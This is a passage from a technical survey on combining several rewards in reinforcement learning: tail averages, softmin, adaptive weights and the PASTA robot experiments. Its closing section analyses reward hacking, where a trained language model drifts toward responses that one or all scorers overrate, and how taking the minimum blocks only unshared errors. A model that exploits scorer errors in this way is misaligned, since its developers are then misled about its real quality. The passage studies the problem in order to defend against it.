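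These experiments are also weaker evidence for the tail average than they seem. In the cart, navigation and TrashBot tasks, the tail was so small that it contained only the worst reward function, so the experiments tested a blend of the mean and the minimum of averages. The best TrashBot policy used $\lambda = 0.8$, which puts most of the weight on the mean. Brown and colleagues did test a wider tail, a 1% tail that covered 20 of 2,000 sampled reward functions. In their example, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. The policy trained on the mean never replaced any. Adding the tail average led to some replacements and greatly reduced the worst losses, with a small drop in average return.

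### The worst rewards or the worst responses

Many papers on quantiles and tail averages in reinforcement learning apply them across the outcomes of a single reward rather than across several rewards. In a table with 100 responses as rows and five rewards as columns, a tail average across rewards averages the lowest scores in each row, or the lowest of the five column averages. A tail average across outcomes averages the worst 5 of the 100 scores in one column.

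*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) belong to the second kind. They use one reward model and train the policy to improve the responses that model scores lowest. This can make terrible responses rarer, but it doesn't protect against errors in the reward model, because a bad response that wrongly gets a high score is left out of the tail.

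The TrashBot experiment included a method of the second kind, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, which focuses on the worst runs under a single learned reward. Its policy collected 1.1 pieces of trash, compared with 8.4 for PG-BROIL. This result is consistent with the distinction, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Training on the worst outcomes also has a sampling cost. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the standard gradient estimate for $N$ outcomes with rewards $R_j$:

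$$\frac{1}{qN} \sum_{R_j \le \hat c} (R_j - \hat c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $\hat c$ is the estimated quantile. An ordinary policy gradient allows any constant baseline, but here the baseline has to be the quantile. Simply applying the usual update to the worst 5% of samples can give an arbitrarily wrong gradient. With 400 samples and a 5% tail, only 20 affect the update, so its variance is high. A tail average across rewards avoids this cost because it leaves out some rewards, not some responses.

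### Blindness to success

Discarding the best outcomes can also stop learning altogether. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, the short path to the target passes a zone where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, so the long path is better when judged by the worst 5% of outcomes. During standard training, the policy took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but these successes were never among the worst 5%, so they never entered the gradient. In most updates, the worst episodes all had the same return, −32, which made the gradient zero.

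A larger batch does not solve this. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if 25% of outcomes are tied at the bottom and training uses the worst 5% of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping the tie within a million updates is below one in ten million. Their remedy starts training with all outcomes and gradually narrows to the chosen tail over the first 80% of the run, while the sampler draws difficult conditions more often. In the maze, narrowing alone led to the risky short path, and with the sampler change alone, training still ignored successful episodes. Only the combination found the long path. The remedy requires some control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides but the real world may not.

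Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, found a remedy that doesn't need this control. The tail average equals the mean of all the quantiles below level $q$:

$$T_q = \frac{1}{q} \int_0^q Q_\beta \, d\beta,$$

where $Q_\beta$ is the quantile at level $\beta$. Adding this expression to the usual tail average therefore leaves the goal unchanged but allows a second way of estimating the gradient. A network learns the quantiles of the future reward from each state, using every sampled run, good or bad. Each run starts with a random quantile level inside the tail, and the algorithm adjusts the level as rewards arrive. The policy update then combines the quantile gradient with the standard one.

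Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze with a 10% tail and 20 runs per update, so the standard estimate used only two runs. Standard training failed, while the combined method quickly and reliably learned the safer path. It also learned the cautious behavior in lunar-landing and pole-balancing tasks. The method averages over many quantiles because a single one ignores all outcomes below it, just as the second lowest reward ignores the lowest. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start.

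### Choosing the rank or the tail share

When five scorers estimate the same quality, using the second-lowest score makes sense if one scorer alone often rates a response too low and four of the five rarely overrate the same response. A developer can check both conditions on responses with trusted labels. If the scorers tend to overrate the same responses, using the second-lowest score instead of the minimum gives less protection against those errors.

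When the rewards measure different requirements, a quantile is suitable only if the designer would accept a response that completely fails any one of them. Designers would rarely accept a complete failure on safety. One solution is to keep essential requirements outside the quantile, for example by training on the lower of the safety score and the second lowest of the other scores. Otherwise, the tail average is better if the scores are on comparable scales.

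With only a few rewards, few tail shares are meaningful. For five rewards, any share up to 20% gives the minimum, 40% averages the two lowest scores and 60% averages the three lowest. With many sampled reward functions, the share can vary more finely. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) analyze how the tail average approaches the worst case as the share shrinks. A 5% tail of 20 functions contains only one function, and averaging over ten at that share would take 200 functions. Mixing in some of the mean may steady training, but Javed and colleagues reported values of the mixing weight $\lambda$ from 0.15 to 0.8, so there is no reliable default.

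If the policy learns nothing at first, training can start with a wide tail and narrow it later. The evidence for this comes from tails across outcomes rather than across rewards, but the first stage would give partial credit on every reward. Whatever the setting, the developer should log each response's lowest score alongside the aggregate. If the aggregate rises while the lowest scores fall, the policy is improving on some rewards at the expense of others.

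## Smoothing the minimum with softmin or slowly updated weights

A tail average gives no weight to rewards above its cutoff, and a reward's weight jumps when its score crosses that cutoff. Softmin gives every reward some weight and changes the weights gradually as the scores change. A closely related method keeps an explicit weight for each reward and shifts the weights a little towards the lowest reward at every training step.

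### Softmin and its error

For scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and a temperature $\tau > 0$, the softmin is

$$S_\tau = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right).$$

A small increase in score $i$ raises the softmin by $w_i$ times that increase, where

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}.$$

These weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger ones. The table shows them for scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

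| Temperature | Weights | Softmin |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (minimum) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.42, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Very high (mean) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 |

The ratio of two weights is $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$, where the gap is the difference between the two scores and $\tau$ is the temperature. If the gap equals the temperature, the lower score gets 2.7 times the weight of the higher one. If the gap is three times the temperature, the lower score gets 20 times the weight.

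Let $m$ be the lowest score. The average inside the logarithm is at most $e^{-m/\tau}$, because no term is larger than that, and at least $e^{-m/\tau}/K$, because one term equals it. Therefore

$$m \le S_\tau \le m + \tau \log K.$$

The softmin equals the minimum when all the scores are tied, and it comes closest to the upper limit when one score is far below the rest. Many papers use a sum instead of the average. This lowers every value by $\tau \log K$ and leaves the weights unchanged, so a per-prompt baseline removes the difference.

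The error can reverse a ranking. At a temperature of 0.1, a response with scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 has a softmin of 0.31, while a response with three scores of 0.25 has a softmin of 0.25. Training on softmin favors the first response, although its lowest score is lower. This can happen only if the two minimums differ by less than $\tau \log K$, which is 0.11 here. At a temperature of 0.04, the second response has the higher softmin because the limit is 0.044 and the minimums differ by 0.05.

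How much this matters depends on what the rewards measure. When they measure different requirements, some sensitivity to the scores above the minimum is useful. The minimum gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) the same value, whereas softmin always gives the second a higher value. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that smoothing separates policies that no other policy can improve on from policies that only tie with them on the worst objective. When the rewards are several estimates of one quality, the same sensitivity lets some of the other models' errors affect the result. If one reward model in five scores a response correctly and the other four overrate it, the softmin can exceed the correct score by up to $\tau \log 5$, or 0.16 at a temperature of 0.1.

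Some implementations multiply each score by its softmin weight and add the results. The PURE method applies a transform of this kind to the scores of reasoning steps. This weighted average differs from the softmin and can fall when a score rises. At a temperature of 0.1, scores of 0.2 and 0.35 give 0.227, but scores of 0.2 and 0.45 give 0.219, because raising the second score shifts enough weight to the lower one to more than offset the increase.

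### What smoothing changes

When each response's reward is the minimum of its scores and training uses an ordinary policy gradient, the objective is already smooth, so softmin only changes the reward. Raising the softmin temperature reduces the noise from imperfect scorers towards that of the mean, and gives partial credit for improving scores other than the lowest.

With pass-or-fail checks, lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of that partial credit in groups where every response fails something, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses fail 1, 2, 2 and 3 of three checks. At a temperature of 0.1, their softmins are 0.110, 0.041, 0.041 and 0, and their advantages are 1.57, −0.18, −0.18 and −1.21. At a temperature of 0.01, the rewards are ten times smaller but the advantages are the same. Lowering the temperature restores the strict objective only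 in groups that contain a full success, which earns 1 while all the others earn close to 0.

The minimum of averages has a kink, and softmin replaces it with a bend whose width is proportional to the temperature. If a training step is wider than the bend, the policy still jumps back and forth across it. In the zigzag example, a step size of 0.05 left the minimum averaging 0.283. With the same step size, softmin at a temperature of 0.1 settles at 0.310, closer to the best possible value of 0.333. At a temperature of 0.01, the oscillation returns, because in this example the step size has to be smaller than the temperature.

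Smoothing also has a theoretical advantage when the goal is a guaranteed convergence rate. In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) train a policy for the worst case over a set of possible environments. They prove that the unsmoothed method eventually reaches the best policy, but they give a rate only for the smoothed one, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ steps to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Reducing the error tenfold may therefore take a thousand times as many steps. Their worst case is over environments, not rewards, and the result doesn't imply that the unsmoothed method is slower in practice.

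### Noise in the averages

A training algorithm has to apply softmin to estimated averages, and noise lowers the result because softmin is concave. For two averages that are truly tied, the expected error is roughly

$$-\frac{s^2}{8\tau},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the gap between them. The formula holds as long as $s$ is not much larger than $\tau$. Take the policy that gives responses scored (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, for which both averages are 0.5. With 64 responses, the estimated minimum averages about 0.45, the softmin at a temperature of 0.1 about 0.48, and the softmin at a temperature of 1 about 0.50. A higher temperature reduces this bias but moves the objective further from the minimum whenever the averages differ.

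Noise also distorts the weights. Suppose reward 1's average is 0.05 below reward 2's and the standard error of the gap is 0.031. At a temperature of 0.01, softmin would give reward 1 a weight of 0.99 without noise, but with noise the weight averages about 0.92 and varies widely between batches. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight averages 0.62 with or without noise. Lowering the temperature far below the noise level makes the weights vary more between batches without making them much more accurate.

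Computing the weights and the gradient from the same batch introduces a further bias. A batch that happens to contain low scores on reward 1 also puts more weight on reward 1, so the errors in the weights and the gradient are correlated. Computing the weights from earlier batches avoids this correlation.

### The PASTA robot experiments

The most detailed comparison of hard and smooth versions comes from Murillo-González and colleagues. They use smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which applies the same smoothing to each objective's weighted shortfall from an ideal value:

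$$-\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the preference weight of objective $i$, $z_i$ is its ideal value and $\mu$ is the smoothing parameter. If all $K$ preference weights are $1/K$ and the ideal values are equal, the formula ranks policies exactly as softmin does at a temperature of $K\mu$. With three objectives, $\mu = 1$ corresponds to a temperature of 3. For scores between 0 and 1, this is close to the mean, since a score of 0 gets only 1.4 times the weight of a score of 1.

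In the main task, a wheeled robot learns in simulation to search for objects and then runs outdoors. It gets separate rewards for finding objects, staying out of an exposed central area and exploring. Murillo-González and colleagues trained policies for eight sets of preference weights with five random seeds and compared them by hypervolume, the volume of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. For a single combination of three scores, the hypervolume is their product, so three scores of about 0.66 would give 0.291.

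| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Hard minimum (Tchebycheff) | 0.122 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 0.01$ | 0.125 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.140 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.165 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 1$ | 0.187 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 5$ | 0.192 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 10$ | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |

The results improve steadily with more smoothing until they match the weighted sum. The best smoothed setting leads the weighted sum by only 0.001, far less than the spread of the results, so among the simpler methods the gain came from moving away from the minimum altogether. The comparison uses hypervolume and leaves out the worst score, which is what the minimum optimizes. Hypervolume favors balanced scores, but one policy can have a higher product of scores than another and still have a lower worst score.

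Besides smoothing, PASTA, proposed by Murillo-González and colleagues, computes a separate policy gradient for each reward and checks pairs of gradients for conflict, meaning that a step along one would lower the other's reward. When two conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1) add up to (−1, 1), a step that lowers the first reward. After projection they become (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.2, 1.4), raises both rewards.

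PASTA lowers the smoothing parameter from 10 to 0.05 over the run, but temporarily raises it if more than 40% of the gradient pairs conflict. In the algorithm as written, the resulting weights only determine how much each reward counts when PASTA trains its critic, the network that predicts future rewards. The policy update adds the projected gradients without weighting them.

### Which part of PASTA helped

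| Version of PASTA | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.291 |
| No reaction to conflict | 0.295 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 5$ | 0.290 |
| Weights 80% equal instead of 15% | 0.291 |
| Fixed smoothing, $\mu = 0.01$ (nearly hard) | 0.276 |
| No annealing | 0.273 |
| Softmin weights in the policy update too | 0.270 |
| Critic trained without weights | 0.264 |
| No projection of conflicting gradients | 0.187 |

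Most of these versions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the small differences among the best ones mean little. Only removing the projection has a large effect, and it leaves PASTA no better than the weighted sum. Conflict between the rewards may therefore matter more than the kink in the minimum.

The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of 0.276 suggests. Nearly hard smoothing inside PASTA makes the critic concentrate on one reward, but the policy still learns from all three. A policy update based on the hard minimum would have only one gradient, so projection would have no effect. The closest test of smoothing in the policy update weighted the projected gradients, and it did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

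Projection also can't replace a max-min objective, because it is designed to avoid steps that harm any reward, even when the lowest reward can improve only at another's expense. In the zigzag example, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projection would cancel both and leave the policy at its starting point, where the minimum is 0.

Murillo-González and colleagues also report higher hypervolumes for PASTA in four simulated locomotion tasks and two tasks with small drones. These results support the method as a whole, but they ran ablations only on the search task.

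### Moving weight towards the lowest reward

The other approach starts from the fact that a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest reward. The max-min problem is therefore a game between two players,

$$\max_\pi \min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,J_i(\pi),$$

where one player chooses the policy and the other chooses weights that add up to 1. After each round, the second player updates its weights by

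$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta J_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta J_j}},$$

and the policy then trains on the new weighted sum. A small $\eta$ makes the weights move slowly.

Repeating the update multiplies the exponentials, so the weights depend on the sum of each reward's past averages. Starting from equal weights, after $n$ rounds they equal the softmin weights of the rewards' averages over all rounds, with temperature $1/(\eta n)$. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the averages stay at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the weights are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21 after two rounds and 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00 after twenty. Because these weights use many batches, one noisy batch has little effect on them.

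Without a correction, the weights keep getting sharper. Softmin corresponds to a version of the game in which the second player pays a price for moving away from equal weights:

$$S_\tau = \min_w \left[\sum_i w_i J_i + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(w \,\|\, \text{equal weights})\right].$$

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build on this form. For rewards with equal preference weights, their update is essentially

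$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i^{\,1-\tau\eta}\,e^{-\eta J_i}}{\sum_j w_j^{\,1-\tau\eta}\,e^{-\eta J_j}}.$$

The exponent $1 - \tau\eta$ gradually reduces the influence of older results on the weights. If the averages stop changing, the weights settle at the softmin weights for temperature $\tau$. Li and colleagues prove convergence for the version in which $\eta$ shrinks as $1/(\tau t)$ in round $t$. Apart from a small correction, the weights then equal the softmin weights of the average of all results so far.

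### Why the last policy may keep cycling

With the two lopsided actions of Park and colleagues, whose rewards are (3, 0) and (0, 3), the policy can alternate between the actions forever. If the first reward has slightly more weight, the best policy always takes the first action. Its average rewards are 3 and 0, so weight moves to the second reward until the best policy always takes the second action, and then the reverse happens. Each of these policies has a minimum average reward of 0, although taking each action half the time would give 1.5.

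A policy that changes gradually circles around the equal mix instead of jumping. If both players start near equality and use exponential updates with a step size of 0.1, one full circle takes about 42 rounds. If they update at the same time, the swings also get about 60% wider with each circle, because each player responds to where the other was one step earlier. Penalizing unequal weights with a coefficient of $\tau = 0.3$ is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one. In such a case, softmin helps mainly by damping the cycle.

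Damping can also act on the policy. Park and colleagues prove that the best value achievable under weights $w$ is a convex, piecewise linear function of $w$. In the example it is the largest of $3w_1$, $3w_2$ and 1, where the 1 comes from the balanced action, and it is lowest at equal weights. That point is itself a kink, where the weights alone don't settle how to mix the two lopsided actions. The entropy bonus that Park and colleagues add does settle it. With a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the policy takes each lopsided action with probability

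$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ this is 0.42, and each reward averages 1.42. For $\alpha = 0.1$ it is almost 0.50, and each averages 1.50. The bonus reduces the rewards only slightly here, but a weaker bonus also provides less damping.

### Why averaging the policies works

Even if the latest policy keeps cycling, the average over all rounds can approach the best compromise. To show this, let $V$ be the best possible minimum, $\bar J_i$ the average of reward $i$ over $T$ rounds, and $R_w$ and $R_\pi$ the totals by which the weight player and the policy player fell short of their best fixed choices in hindsight.

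1. The weights did almost as well as putting everything on the reward with the lowest average, so the weighted reward averaged at most $\min_i \bar J_i + R_w/T$.
2. The policies did almost as well as the best single policy for the average weights. That policy earns at least $V$, because a max-min policy earns at least $V$ under any weights. The weighted reward therefore averaged at least $V - R_\pi/T$.
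3. Together, these give

$$\min_i \bar J_i \ge V - \frac{R_w + R_\pi}{T}.$$

With suitable step sizes, both shortfalls grow only as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For five rewards between 0 and 1, the weights contribute at most about 0.09 to the gap after 100 rounds and 0.009 after 10,000. The argument does not guarantee that the last policy is good.

To use the result, a developer needs a policy that achieves these averages. The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues, as Li and colleagues describe it, returns a random mixture of the past policies, picking one for each new episode and following it throughout. Li and colleagues instead return a single policy. They average how often the past policies visited each state and took each action, then compute the action probabilities from those averages. Suppose one policy reaches a state in 90% of episodes and always turns left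 there, while another reaches it in 10% and always turns right. The combined policy turns left there 90% of the time, whereas averaging the two policies' action probabilities directly would give 50%.

Li and colleagues prove that the gap for their single policy also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, while every policy used during learning satisfies the safety constraints with high probability. The guarantee applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions and requires a known safe policy to start from. The method also needs many runs, since each round takes one for the main policy and one more for every reward, to learn the ideal values.

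For a language model, the simplest equivalent is to save checkpoints throughout the run and choose one at random for each response. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does not carry the same guarantee. Even the correct mixture balances the rewards only on average across responses, so it is unsuitable if every response must meet every requirement.

### Weight floors

Exponential weights can become so small that they take a long time to recover. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and one of two rewards stays 0.5 above the other for 100 rounds. The higher reward's weight falls to about $10^{-11}$. If the other reward then stays 0.5 higher, the weights take another 100 rounds to become equal, or about 12 rounds if each weight has a floor of 0.05.

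PASTA's floor mixes the softmin weights with equal weights,

$$(1-\rho)\,w_i + \frac{\rho}{K},$$

and uses $\rho = 0.15$, so each of three rewards always keeps a weight of at least 0.05. When Murillo-González and colleagues lowered $\rho$ to 0.05, the hypervolume fell from 0.291 to 0.261. They suspect that neglected rewards then had too little influence on the critic. A permanent floor also changes the objective. If the remaining weight is all on the lowest reward, the policy trains on $(1-\rho)$ times the minimum plus $\rho$ times the mean. For the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, this is 0.24. Li and colleagues avoid this in the long run by shrinking their floor as $1/t^2$.

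*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to complete tasks across several software services. In each group of eight attempts, a criterion's weight is 0.01 plus the share of attempts that failed it. An attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it met. If the pass rates are 100%, 75% and 25%, an attempt that meets only the first two criteria earns 0.26, compared with 0.67 under equal weights. A criterion that every attempt fails gets the largest weight but doesn't help distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

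Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average score across eight benchmarks by 1.2 points, but slightly lowered the score on one of them. The model had already learned from successful examples, which accounted for most of the total improvement of 9.2 points. Yang and colleagues recompute the weights for every group, so the method reacts quickly to weak criteria but doesn't smooth over time as slowly updated weights do.

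### A case where smoothing was redundant

In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on robot tasks that require several conditions to hold at once, such as two drones being at two target positions. They gave the policy extra reward for getting closer to its goal and measured closeness by the condition furthest from being met. Under this minimum, only the drone that is further behind can earn the extra reward at any moment.

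Cloete and colleagues replaced the minimum with a smooth product rather than softmin. Closeness runs from −1 to 0 while a condition is unmet. For two drones with closeness −0.5 and −0.2, the minimum is −0.5 and the product form gives $(1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.2) - 1 = -0.6$. If the second drone advances to −0.1, the minimum stays the same but the product form rises to −0.55. Although this signal is more informative, they found only "inconsequential" gains with both the drones and a robot arm.

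They attribute this to how the algorithm assigns credit. It credits each action with the rewards of many later steps, and the drones take turns being further behind over those steps, so the update already averages over both cases. If one drone stays far behind throughout, a smooth minimum gives the other little weight anyway.

Other changes mattered far more. The arm must grasp a cube before carrying it to a target, but the plain minimum guided the gripper towards a point between the cube and the target, and success stalled at around 10%. Once Cloete and colleagues rewarded grasping before moving, the full method succeeded in 76% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task.

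The extra reward in this experiment can change how quickly training finds the best policy but not which policy is best, so the result isn't evidence about smoothing a minimum that is itself the objective. A language model that receives all its scores at the end of a response also has no later steps to average over. However, averaging over a batch of responses with different lowest rewards has a similar effect, which is another reason to expect little from smoothing the per-response minimum.

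Direct evidence for language models is scarce. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) replaces a hard maximum with a smooth one, and its method reached a higher peak held-out score than GRPO (1.43 vs. 1.27). But the maximum is over possible responses under a single reward model, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

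### Setting the temperature

A temperature only has meaning relative to the scores, so the rewards need a common scale first. The designer can then decide on the smallest drop in the lowest score, $\delta$, that gains elsewhere must never offset. The error bound guarantees this if

$$\tau \le \frac{\delta}{\log K}.$$

For five rewards and $\delta = 0.1$, the temperature should be at most 0.06. When the algorithm applies softmin to averages, there is little benefit in lowering the temperature far below the standard error of the gap between the two lowest averages. If that standard error exceeds the limit set by $\delta$, larger batches or more slowly updated weights are better than a higher temperature.

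The effective number of rewards that influence training, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is convenient to log. For the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, it is 1.7 at a temperature of 0.1 and 2.8 at a temperature of 1. Softmin behaves like the minimum when this value is near 1 and like the mean when it is near $K$. A value near $K$ is normal when the scores are nearly tied, but if they are far apart, it means the temperature is too high.

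Starting with a high temperature and lowering it lets the policy learn from all the rewards early in training. In PASTA, removing this schedule reduced the hypervolume from 0.291 to 0.273, although a well-chosen fixed temperature did as well as the full method. If the temperature falls linearly from 10 to 0.05, it stays above 1 for the first 90% of the run, so the objective is close to a weighted sum for most of training. Multiplying the temperature by a constant factor at each step would bring it below 1 after 43% of the run.

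Lowering the temperature lowers the softmin even when the policy hasn't changed, as in the first example, where it falls from 0.42 to 0.28. Training curves at different temperatures are therefore not comparable, and developers should judge checkpoints by the hard minimum on a fixed set of prompts. If training on the per-response minimum is already steady with continuous scores, developers have little reason to add a temperature.

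## Which scoring errors the minimum blocks, and how to test for the rest

The minimum, the tail average and softmin are computed only from the scores. When several scorers estimate the same quality, how well these methods protect against reward hacking depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes.

### Shared and individual errors

Write the score that scorer $i$ gives a response as

$$r_i = q + c + u_i,$$

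where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is the scorer's individual error. All three can differ between responses. Afrin and Shihab use this split in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a judge's score as the true reward plus bias and noise, and describes reward hacking as growth of the bias during training. The minimum of the scores is

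$$\min_i r_i = q + c + \min_i u_i.$$

Taking the minimum blocks overrating by individual scorers as long as at least one scorer avoids it, as Coste and colleagues argued, but an error that all the scorers share remains in full, no matter how many scorers there are.

To see where this leads the policy, start from the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

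An error of size $d$ multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{d/\beta}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much true reward a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward. The loss depends on the same exponential factor. The table applies the formula to three kinds of response with $\beta = 0.25$.

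| Response | True quality | Five scores | Starting policy | Trained on mean | Trained on minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 37% | 64% |
| One scorer overrates it | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2% | 42% | 0.02% |
| All five overrate it | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1% | 21% | 36% |

Training on the mean lowers average true quality from 0.97 to 0.37, and training on the minimum lowers it to 0.64. The minimum almost eliminates the response that one scorer overrates, but some of that response's probability moves to the response that all five overrate. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on the minimum gives that response 99.6% of the time.

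### When the minimum beats the mean

Suppose each of five scorers independently overrates 1% of responses by 10 points. One such error adds 2 points to the mean and nothing to the minimum. All five overrate the same response only about once in 10 billion responses, while at least one error raises the mean on 4.9% of responses.

That is rare for a single response, but optimization searches for high scores. The simplest model of this search is best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest aggregate score. The next table shows the average true quality of the selected response for $N = 100$, with true quality drawn from a standard normal distribution. Selecting with a perfect scorer would give an average of 2.5.

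| Scoring error | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Each scorer independently overrates 1% of responses by 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Each scorer independently underrates 1% of responses by 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Normal errors, shared variance 0.2, individual variance 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| All five overrate the same 5% of responses by 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When errors are normally distributed, the minimum is a less accurate guide to quality than the mean, with an error variance of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.45 \approx 0.56$ compared with $0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36$. But using the minimum lowers the quality of the selected outputs only slightly, and blocking rare, large overratings brings a substantial gain. This is a reasonable argument for the minimum if a developer doesn't know how the errors are distributed.

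The argument is weaker when a scorer makes systematic mistakes. Random underrating does little harm because a hundred responses usually include other good ones. But if one scorer takes 3 points off every answer that admits uncertainty, the mean of five scores falls by 0.6 and the minimum can fall by the full 3. The policy then learns to avoid good answers that admit uncertainty.

Afrin and Shihab compared the mean and the minimum on real data. A small language model generated 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, and five public reward models scored them. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the highest minimum score and 9 for the best single reward model. The mean and the minimum differ by only one problem, so this test gives no reason to prefer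 either.

### Agreement cannot reveal a shared error

If all five scorers give a response 0.9, its true quality could be 0.9 with no error or 0.6 with a shared error of 0.3. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions or an outside measure of quality, no analysis of the scores can separate true quality from a shared error that varies between responses. The proof concerns the scores themselves, so it applies to the minimum as much as to the mean. A log of which reward is active can't reveal a shared error either.

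The error variance of the minimum can rise even when the scorers disagree less. With a shared error variance of 0.2 and an individual error variance of 0.8, five scores have an average variance of 0.64 around their own mean, and the minimum has an error variance of 0.56. Swapping the shared and individual variances lowers the average variance around the mean to 0.16 but raises the error variance of the minimum to 0.89.

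Choosing scorers whose errors have a low correlation is only a partial solution. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose each of three scorers wrongly passes 10% of responses, and any two of them both wrongly pass 5%. There may be no response that all three wrongly pass, in which case the minimum never wrongly passes one. Or all three may wrongly pass the same 5%, in which case the minimum does too.

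Chen found that all 67 language models tested failed the same 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Chen measured wrong answers rather than inflated scores, but scorers may also make the same error together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Before training on a minimum, a developer should therefore take responses of known quality and count how often all the scorers overrate the same one.

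### How far selection can inflate the score

Afrin and Shihab also bound the overstatement, which is the amount by which the selected response's aggregate score exceeds its true quality. They assume that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. When the scorers' mean selects the best of $N$ responses, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v \log N},$$

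where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error if the errors are normal. For $v = 0.36$, the bound is 1.82 with 100 responses and 2.58 with 10,000, so a hundred times more search raises it by only 41%. Adding scorers helps less than one might hope. Even with an unlimited number, $v$ would fall only to the shared variance of 0.2, and the bound for 100 responses would be 1.36.

The bound covers the mean and other averages with fixed weights. The minimum is not such an average, because the scorer that sets it varies between responses. However, the minimum can't exceed the mean, so its overstatement satisfies the same bound. This is limited reassurance, since an aggregate can avoid overstatement by scoring everything too low.

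A second bound limits the true quality lost by not selecting the best of the $N$ responses. It does not carry over in the same way, because this loss also depends on how much the aggregate underrates good responses, and the minimum can underrate them more than the mean does.

Another theorem by Afrin and Shihab covers any fixed rule, including the minimum, if the scores have known limits and two outside measures of quality are available. In their math test, the theorem's bound was too loose to be useful. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for limited data was 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017. They calculate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

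These results apply to a limited search. During a long training run, the policy moves towards responses on which the scorers' errors may not average zero, and if they don't, the guarantees no longer hold.

### What adding more scorers achieves

Monteiro Paes and colleagues study policies trained optimally on the mean of $n$ independently trained reward models. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn if trained on the average of all the reward models that the same process could produce, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward if that average is unbiased, but if it is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the behavior that the bias rewards.

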